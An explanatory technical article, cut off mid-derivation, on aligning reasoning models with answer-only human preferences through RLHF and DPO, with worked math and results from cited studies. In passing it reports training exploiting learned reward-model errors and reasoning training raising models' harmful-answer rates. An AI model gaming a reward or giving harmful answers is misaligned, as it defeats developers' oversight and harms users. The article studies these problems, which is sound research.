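# Aligning reasoning models with human preferences when the reasoning trace is not what is judged

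## Reasoning models, preference training and DPO

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before its final answer to the user. In preference training, people, or a model that stands in for them, compare outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs they preferred. This method is awkward to apply to reasoning models because the comparison usually concerns only the answer, while the training has to change a model that produces both a trace and an answer.

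Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model answers twice. The first time, it writes a 900-token trace (a token is a word or a piece of one) about salt, bleach and the effect of hot water on wool, then four sentences advising the person to blot the stain, use cold water, add a little wool detergent and avoid rubbing. The second time, the trace is 2,400 tokens long, largely repeats itself, and ends in a correct but tiresome list of eleven steps. A rater sees the two answers side by side and picks the short one. The record of that choice contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, and omits both traces. The developer wants the model to answer more like the short version in future, but it is much less clear what the rater's choice implies for the traces.

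Traces of that length are common. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. In its sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning, leaving 162 for the visible answer.

### The trace, the answer and two senses of "hidden"

Write $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer. The literature calls the model a policy, $\pi$, because it is a rule for choosing what to write next. Since the trace comes first and the answer follows from the prompt and the trace together, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, set out:

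$$\pi(r, y \mid x) = \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, r)$$

The left side is the joint probability of one particular trace and the answer after it. If a trace had probability 0.2 and the answer had probability 0.5 given that trace, the joint probability would be 0.1. Real values are far smaller. Many traces can lead to the same answer, so the marginal probability of the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the sum of the joint probabilities over all of them.

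People use "hidden" in two senses when they describe the trace. The everyday sense is that somebody cannot see it. OpenAI does not return raw reasoning tokens to its customers, only summaries on request. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason, and when the company launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it also cited competitive advantage. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* criticised the decision to hide the tokens as a step backwards for people who build on these systems. Anthropic leaves out the thinking text of Claude 5 and later models unless a developer asks for a summary. This kind of hiding is a product decision, and a developer can reverse it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a model whose parameters anyone can download, which puts the trace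 in an "analysis" channel and the answer in a "final" channel, so whoever runs it can read both.

A judge may or may not see the reasoning trace. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the entire response, including the trace.

In statistics, a hidden or latent variable is one that is part of how the data arose but that the data do not record. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the reasoning trace as such a variable. The model draws a trace, then draws an answer given that trace, and the training data specify only the answer. A preference dataset that lists prompts and answers also leaves out the traces. A developer that sampled the answers from its own model may well have the traces on file, but each is a single draw from the many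 that could have led to the same answer, and the rater's choice does not refer to it. Showing every trace to every user would not solve this problem as long as raters still compared answers.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The established way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected output. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, on these pairs. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs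 a single score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with high scores.

Comparisons are easier to use than marks out of ten because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the marks people give are inconsistent. Something then has to connect comparisons to scores, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has an underlying reward $R(x, y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

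$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. The formula leaves room for disagreement, and it needs to: the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

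The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to the wine question would change no prediction. The derivation of DPO relies on this fact. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises $-\log \sigma(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-))$ over the pairs, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. This loss is small when the model scores the preferred response well above the other. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy for labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% for other labellers.

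So a reward model is a rough instrument, and it gets rougher on text unlike the text it learned from. Training that pushes the score up without restraint can drift into exactly that territory, where outputs score well and people dislike them. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

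The first term is the average reward of the policy's own outputs, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, of the log of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. If the reference gives the short wine answer and the long list half the time each, and the new policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the KL divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies in this example changes it to about 0.51.

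Today's reasoning models get their abilities mainly from a different kind of reinforcement learning, which uses checkable answers and needs no raters. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI drew 16 outputs for each question and scored them with a fixed rule. The rule compared a mathematical result with the known one or ran code against test cases, and it gave a further reward for marking off the trace in the required format. Training made the outputs that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely, and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen large-scale training exploit their errors. But Tang and colleagues point out that such rules exist mostly where the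 correct answer is short and easy to match. No rule of that kind can determine which advice about the jumper a person would rather read.

### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

RLHF involves several models and a reinforcement learning loop, and it is hard to tune. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the loop is unnecessary for preference pairs. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the pairs. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models. The derivation starts from the penalised objective above and has four steps.

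**The best policy.** Write the KL term out as an average of log-ratios and divide the objective by $-\beta$. Maximising reward minus penalty then becomes minimising the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}R(x,y)$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$ the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy: the reference, reweighted towards outputs with high reward. In the wine example, let the short answer earn 1 and the long list 0, from an even start. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the short answer 73% of the time, and with $\beta =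 0.1$ practically always.

**The reward as a log-ratio.** Take logs of the definition and solve for the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute.

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, so it cancels, and the rater's preference can be written in terms of only the best policy and the reference.

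**The loss.** Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. An output's log-ratio is the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The margin $m$ is the preferred output's log-ratio minus the rejected one's:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

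The average is over the pairs in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the rewriting loses no generality if the reference gives every response some probability, because any reward function then equals $\beta$ times some policy's log-ratio, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 57% for the reinforcement learning baseline.

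The gradient of the loss for one pair shows what training does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected output. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large for pairs the policy still ranks incorrectly and close to zero for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

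An ordinary model answers the wine question with no reasoning trace. It assigns each token a probability given the text so far, so one pass through the model gives the exact log-probability of an answer as a sum over its tokens. Suppose the reference gives the short answer a log-probability of −42 (a probability of about 6 in 10 billion billion) and the long list −55. After some training, the policy gives them −40 and −58. The log-ratios are +2 and −3, so the margin is 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the policy implies a 62% chance that a rater prefers the short answer. The table compares this with the start of training and a case where the policy has moved the wrong way.

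| State of the policy | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Implied preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (equal to the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Moved the right way | +2 | −3 | 5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Moved the wrong way | −3 | +2 | −5 | 38% | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The reference model already gave the short answer a much higher probability than the long one, but this does not reduce the loss, because only changes relative to the reference count. The loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47 as +2 and −3, even though −1 means the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training.

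### Bias and variance

Each training step estimates the gradient from a small sample of the dataset instead of computing it over the whole. The estimate can be wrong in two ways. Bias is how far the average estimate is from the true gradient, and variance is how much the estimates differ from one sample to the next.

If a person weighs 70 kg, a scale that always reads 72 has a bias of 2 kg and no variance. A second scale that reads 67 or 73 with equal chance has no bias, but its readings lie 3 kg from their average, so its variance is 9. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance. It is 4 for the first scale and 9 for the second, so the first is more accurate for a single weighing. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the second scale's variance, and therefore its mean squared error, to 1, while the first scale's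 error stays at 4 because every reading is 72.

The same arithmetic holds for a gradient, which has one entry for each model parameter, and the variances of the entries add up. In DPO on an ordinary model with a fixed dataset, the variance comes from which pairs are sampled. With a reasoning model, it also comes from which traces are sampled. Two traces that end in the same answer can have very different probabilities and lengths, and Zhu and colleagues regard the resulting variance in the gradient as a major obstacle to stable training.

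## Why preference training of reasoning models has been studied so little

In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues claimed that nobody had systematically studied how to align large reasoning models with human preferences. The only public discussion they knew of was a few remarks in technical reports from DeepSeek-AI and OpenAI. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces DeepSeek-AI's short remark in a footnote. In it, DeepSeek-AI describes a second stage of reinforcement learning that makes the model more helpful and less harmful "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities".

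### Testing the claim

The claim is too strong as stated. A year earlier, researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University had used DPO in *Thinking LLMs* (2024) on outputs that contained a thought and a response, with a judge that read only the response. They reported results on the two chat benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues later chose. In September 2025, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) described 40 training runs in which models wrote a trace before answering and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the answer. Zhu and colleagues mention neither paper in their review of related work.

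A narrower claim still holds, because the earlier work differs from that of Zhu and colleagues in its starting models and its aim. Both earlier groups taught ordinary Llama or Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to write traces, whereas Zhu and colleagues began with models that already wrote long ones. The earlier groups asked whether thinking improves chat, and *Thinking LLMs* passes the thought and the response to DPO as one output. Zhu and colleagues ask which loss is correct when raters have judged only the answer, and how far the usual substitute departs from it.

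Several papers from 2026 study closely related problems but don't address this one directly. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, weight the trace and the answer separately in the loss to make models harder to trick into harmful answers. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) treats the trace as a condition for the answer, to reduce hallucination in models that take images as input. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) studies whether written reasoning is faithful. It applies DPO to Qwen3-8B with the trace switched on, but only as an extension in an appendix, with one training seed. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, come closest, but nine months after Zhu and colleagues, they still complain that the rewards in use mostly evaluate the final response and give little guidance about the trace. A search of arXiv for BVPO,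 the name of Zhu and colleagues' method, finds no later paper that builds on it, although a paper could use the idea without the name.

### Causes of the neglect

Researchers put most of their effort into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which needs no raters. Bhaskar and colleagues list mathematics, code, science problems, puzzles and games among its applications. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes a growing interest in using even preference pairs to improve mathematics and coding, including through methods that label each step of a long chain by its contribution to the correct answer. Researchers also had some reason to expect little benefit elsewhere. *Thinking LLMs* cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, who found that step-by-step prompting did not help on tasks outside mathematics and logic.

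Suitable data was also lacking. Preference datasets omit the reasoning traces, and people usually leave their thoughts out of what they write. *Thinking LLMs* points out that collecting human thoughts would be difficult and expensive, and that they might not be useful to a language model.

Reward models have the same limitation, because developers train them on those datasets. In mathematics, a judge can often check a trace one step at a time. Liu and colleagues argue that this does not work for open-ended requests, where there is no single route to a good answer and a trace may be valuable because it considers what the user wanted. For each preference pair, they had GPT-4o write a checklist of what made the preferred response better. GPT-4o then scored the traces against the checklist and scored the answers separately. The two scores had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.50, so answer quality accounts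 for at most about a quarter of the variation in trace scores. The true figure may be lower, because the same model gave both scores. Hu and colleagues also found mismatches in safety training, where about 15% of the failures they examined had sound reasoning before an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning before a safe one.

A developer can work around the lack of trace data and trace judges by letting the model write its own traces and judging only the answers, as *Thinking LLMs* did in 2024 and DeepSeek-AI did for helpfulness. These two gaps therefore better explain why the methods are crude than why so few people tried them.

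Commercial secrecy also only partly explains the lack of research. OpenAI and Anthropic do not return raw traces, and neither does Google. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to teach their models the format, but they could not get its real traces and had to prompt it for a simulated trace instead. These companies also disclose little about how they carry out the preference stage. Since January 2025, however, anyone has been able to download DeepSeek's reasoning models and read everything they write, and Zhu and colleagues used three of these models.

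Finally, long traces increase the computation needed for each training pair. If traces and answers are as long as those in OpenAI's sample usage record, including the traces gives a preference pair about seven times as many tokens, and DPO needs the probability of every token under both the policy and the reference. Huang and colleagues measured a milder effect when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,000 safety examples. Training on examples with long traces took 47% more time than training on examples with short, fixed ones, and hardly any more memory. The whole run still took only 15 minutes on eight H200 processors. These timings exclude the time needed to generate the traces, which matters more for preference pairs because the model has to produce several candidates per prompt. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes 8 or 16 candidates as standard for repeated rounds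 of DPO in mathematics. Its experiments run with thinking switched off, partly to avoid the extra computation of optimising the traces.

The appeal of checkable tasks seems to be the strongest of these causes, because it also affected groups with open models and enough computing power. This is an inference from what people published, since none of these papers surveys researchers about their reasons.

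### Instruction following and helpfulness

The neglect matters more if reasoning training changes a model's other behaviour. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines this with MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check, such as replying in Chinese or using no commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed all the added instructions on 50.71% of the problems.

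A low score alone does not show that reasoning training caused it, so Fu and colleagues also trained four Qwen models on mathematics. They tried imitating another model's long traces, imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the strict score before and after training.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Imitation, then RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
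| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 7.86% | 7.86% | 9.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 7.86% | 7.62% | 10.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 7.86% | 7.14% | 8.33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 8.09% | 8.57% | 7.85% |

All twelve scores fell, but most of the drops were small. Two points on this test is eight or nine problems, a difference chance could easily produce. Only Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell by clearly more than that, while its accuracy on mathematics rose from 13.59% to between 23% and 33% in the same runs. The models also followed few instructions to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. In a variant of the last column, Fu and colleagues added a small reward for marking off the trace from the answer. Qwen2.5-7B then kept most of its original score, at 14.52%, but gained less in mathematics.

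Trace length seems to be part of the mechanism. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's output). With responses capped at about 1,000 tokens, its strict instruction-following score rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, but its mathematics got worse. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, the strict score dropped to 14.29% and mathematics improved. They explain this by the amount of text a long trace puts between the user's instruction and the answer. To test the explanation, they repeated the instruction at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's strict score rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, which shows that it could follow many of the instructions it had previously failed to follow, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

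Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, even without any extra training. They told models to reason step by step before answering IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, and scores fell for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. From reading the outputs, Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning helped with some formatting and wording rules, but that models often planned the content and neglected a simple word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. The exception, Mixtral, rose from 53.0% to 56.4%, but it too scored lower on ComplexBench, a test with more complicated instructions.

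These prompting results are weak evidence about models trained to reason, for which Li and colleagues found much smaller differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model DeepSeek built it from. The two DeepSeek models scored nearly the same on ComplexBench. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through a preference stage after its reasoning training, while the small models in Fu and colleagues' experiments had not. One would expect this pattern if preference training repairs the damage, but DeepSeek-R1 is also vastly larger, and none of these experiments separates the two explanations.

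The evidence on general helpfulness is similar. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics did worse than standard instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a collection of real user requests. When they trained models to think using a preference-based reward, thinking improved chat performance. Zhu and colleagues tested their three starting models, none of which had been through RLHF, with and without the trace. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model won 15.7% of comparisons with a trace and 15.2% without, so thousands of tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. The newer 8-billion-parameter model improved more, winning 48.7% with a trace and 37.5% without, but its scores with and without a trace were almost identical on Arena-Hard, the other chat benchmark.

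Users sometimes give instructions about the trace itself, for example to reason in a certain language or within a certain length. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss on six kinds of these instructions, and even the best model followed them in fewer than 25% of its traces. A rater who sees only answers could not notice these failures.

### Refusing harmful requests

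Huang and colleagues measured the effect on safety using s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from Qwen-32B-instruct. They gave each version 1,000 harmful prompts and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. Then they trained the reasoning model to imitate refusals from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each refusal with a short, fixed trace, while SafeChain has long traces. Reasoning accuracy in the table is the average over three mathematics and science benchmarks.

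| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated them but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) later defined it as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after, or zero if there is no drop. By that definition, the tax is 30.91 points for DirectRefusal and 7.09 for SafeChain. The results vary with the model. Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model gave harmful answers to 50.7% and 29.5% of the prompts. SafeChain training lowered the second model,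 LIMO32B, by eight points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and did not reduce its harmful answers.

Other results suggest that reasoning can make models safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, ranks three reasoning models as the safest: two sizes of gpt-oss and a Qwen3 model. It credits their ability to reason and reflect. The ranking cannot establish that, because the models' training also differed in many other ways, and the same study warns that post-training and distillation can make models less safe. Hu and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on safety examples with and without written reasoning, then attacked both versions with disguised harmful requests. On average, 25.99% of the attacks succeeded against the version trained without reasoning and 7.57% against the version trained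 with it, while general usefulness was about the same. Reasoning can evidently support safety when the training data contain reasoning about safety, which the traces used to train s1.1-32B did not.

The safety tax may also be avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts to reduce it, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training, while *SAVeR$^2$* uses reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of one of their models, DeepSeek32B, by only about one point. The SafeChain traces came from a model in the same DeepSeek-R1 family, and they suspect that examples similar to a model's own writing do less harm.

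That guess fits a result from Zhu and colleagues, whose three models each wrote their own training pairs and did no worse at mathematics on average after ordinary DPO. But these pairs were about general conversation, whereas Huang and colleagues used refusals, and DPO, unlike plain imitation, measures every change against a reference policy. Because the two studies differ in all three ways, comparing them cannot show which difference protected the models' reasoning.

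## The loss over final answers and why it cannot be computed

When Zhu and colleagues trained their three models with ordinary DPO, they ranked the candidates by final answer alone, but the loss used the probability of each trace and answer together. Only a small change to the derivation of DPO is needed to get a loss that matches comparisons of answers, but that loss is much harder to train with because it contains a probability that nobody can calculate exactly.

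### From compared answers to a loss

Suppose again that a rater prefers the four sentences about the wine stain to the eleven-step list and sees neither trace. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to answers. Each answer has a reward $R(x,y)$ that does not depend on the trace, so two identical answers get the same reward whatever the model wrote before them. This is a mild assumption about a rater who sees only answers.

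If the developer also applies the KL penalty to answers alone, the steps that led to DPO work as before, with $y$ now standing for the answer instead of the whole output. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the best policy for a model that reasons before it answers. As before, it is the reference reweighted by $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, but the probabilities are now those of answers. They use this formula to learn a reward from expert answers, without any preference pairs, but DPO needs the same one. The rest of the DPO derivation then gives the marginal loss:

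$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y^+) - \rho(y^-)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\sum_r \pi_\theta(r, y \mid x)}{\sum_r \pi_{\text{ref}}(r, y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the marginal log-ratio of an answer. The loss has the same form as for an ordinary model, but each preference pair requires four sums over traces, two under the policy and two under the reference. The reference is frozen, so a developer could in principle compute its two sums once and store them, but the policy's sums change at every training step.

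Zhu and colleagues call this loss statistically optimal because it directly models the preference over final answers. This fairly describes how the loss treats the data, since minimising it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible and uses only information in the dataset. But the derivation also depended on measuring the penalty on answers, so other losses are not necessarily wrong.

### The size of the sum

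For an ordinary model, one forward pass gives the probability of an answer because the answer directly follows the prompt. A reasoning model writes a trace between the prompt and the answer, so the probability of the answer is a sum over every possible trace. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible traces of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had evaluated $10^{18}$ traces every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{36}$ of them.

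Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, to which the model gives almost no probability, so the count overstates the difficulty. But even without them, there are too many traces to sum over. Suppose the model has only one plausible next token at nine positions out of ten, and two at the tenth. A 1,000-token trace then has $2^{100}$ plausible versions, or about $10^{30}$. In some simpler models with hidden sequences, an algorithm can shorten the sum by merging paths that arrive at the same state, because what follows depends only on that state. A language model's next token depends on all the text so far, so two traces that differ in even one early word cannot be merged.

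Training needs the gradient of the log-probability, and the same sum turns up there. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treated the trace as a latent variable two years before Tang and colleagues did, in order to train models on questions with known answers. In the notation used here, their gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r \mid x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r, y \mid x)$$

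The weight $\pi_\theta(r \mid x, y)$ is the posterior probability of the trace $r$, given the prompt $x$ and the final answer $y$. An exact update would therefore use every trace that could have led to the answer, weighted by this probability.

Traces sampled from the posterior would give an unbiased estimate of this gradient, but they are hard to get because a model writes the trace before the answer. One way is to keep generating until the required answer comes up, which, as Phan and colleagues note, takes $1/\pi(y \mid x)$ attempts on average. This is practical when the answer is a letter in a multiple-choice test, but an answer with a log-probability of −42, the value assumed earlier for the short wine answer, would take about 1.7 billion billion attempts. Traces that the policy writes without regard to the answer are easy to get, but Tang and colleagues point out that they give a biased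 estimate. The formula takes the logarithm of an average over traces, which differs from the average of the logarithms, although using several traces brings the estimate closer.

The probability of the answer given the one recorded trace, $\pi(y \mid x, r)$, takes less compute because it needs only a single pass, but it is not the overall probability of the answer. The short answer is fairly likely after a trace that ends with a plan to write four sentences about blotting, and practically impossible after one that ends with an outline of eleven steps. Comparing $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, r)$ does not fix this, because their ratio reflects only changes in how the model answers after that particular trace. If training led the model to plan short answers more often and changed nothing else, the ratio would stay at one.

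### A model with two traces

In a hypothetical model with only two traces, A and B, and two answers, the sum over traces can be done by hand. The reference model picks each trace with probability 0.5. It gives the preferred answer with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, and otherwise gives the rejected answer. After training, the policy picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, but its answer probabilities after each trace are unchanged.

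| Output | Reference | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trace A, preferred answer | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Trace B, preferred answer | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| **Preferred answer, marginal** | **0.50** | **0.62** |
| Trace A, rejected answer | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Trace B, rejected answer | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| **Rejected answer, marginal** | **0.50** | **0.38** |

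The marginal log-ratios are $\ln(0.62/0.50) = \ln 1.24$ for the preferred answer and $\ln(0.38/0.50) = \ln 0.76$ for the rejected one. Leaving out $\beta$, the marginal margin is

$$m = \ln 1.24 - \ln 0.76 = 0.215 + 0.274 = 0.49$$

This margin implies a 62% chance that a rater picks the preferred answer when $\beta = 1$, but only a 51% chance when $\beta = 0.1$.

A developer who compared the answers' probabilities after a given trace would miss the improvement. Both models give the preferred answer a probability of 0.8 after trace A and 0.2 after trace B, so every log-ratio is zero. The models differ only in how often they produce each trace. The posterior over traces also differs, since trace A comes before 80% of the reference's preferred answers and 90% of the policy's.

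### Penalising whole outputs instead

Reinforcement learning on reasoning models usually penalises changes to the whole output, including the trace. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) defines its objective this way, with a reward that depends only on whether the output contains the correct answer. Tang and colleagues prove one result for a penalty on the trace alone, but in their experiments they penalise the full output, as is common. Cai and colleagues derive their formula with a penalty on answers but then train with GRPO, which DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and which usually applies its penalty to every token.

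The chain rule for probabilities shows how the two penalties are related. A joint probability is the probability of the answer times the posterior probability of the trace, so the joint log-ratio is the marginal log-ratio plus a log-ratio of posteriors. Averaging over the policy's own outputs gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(r,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r,y \mid x)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(r \mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x,y)\big)\Big]$$

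In the two-trace example, the KL divergence over whole outputs is 0.082. Of this, 0.029 comes from the change in the answers and 0.053 from the change in which traces lead to each answer.

Several papers state this relationship in other settings. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out the same equation for outputs sorted into correct and incorrect ones. *EPO* (2025), a method for generating protein structures, relies on the KL divergence over whole outputs never being smaller than the one over final results. Diffusion image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps, raise the same difficulty, because people judge only the finished picture and its probability is a sum over all the paths that could produce it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how Diffusion-DPO moves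 the penalty from pictures to whole paths. The method still involves a posterior that nobody can compute, because the path behind a rated picture is usually unknown, whereas a developer who sampled answers from a reasoning model has one trace for each answer.

Now suppose the reward depends only on the answer. Among all policies with the same answer probabilities, the average reward is the same and so is the first term on the right of the equation. The cheapest of them makes the second term zero, which means that it keeps the reference's posterior over traces. The formula for the best policy under the whole-output penalty gives the same result:

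$$\pi^*(r,y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r,y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential does not contain $r$, so summing over traces gives exactly the answer probabilities that Cai and colleagues derived. Dividing the joint probability by the marginal one then leaves $\pi^*(r \mid x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x,y)$. It follows that, for every trace,

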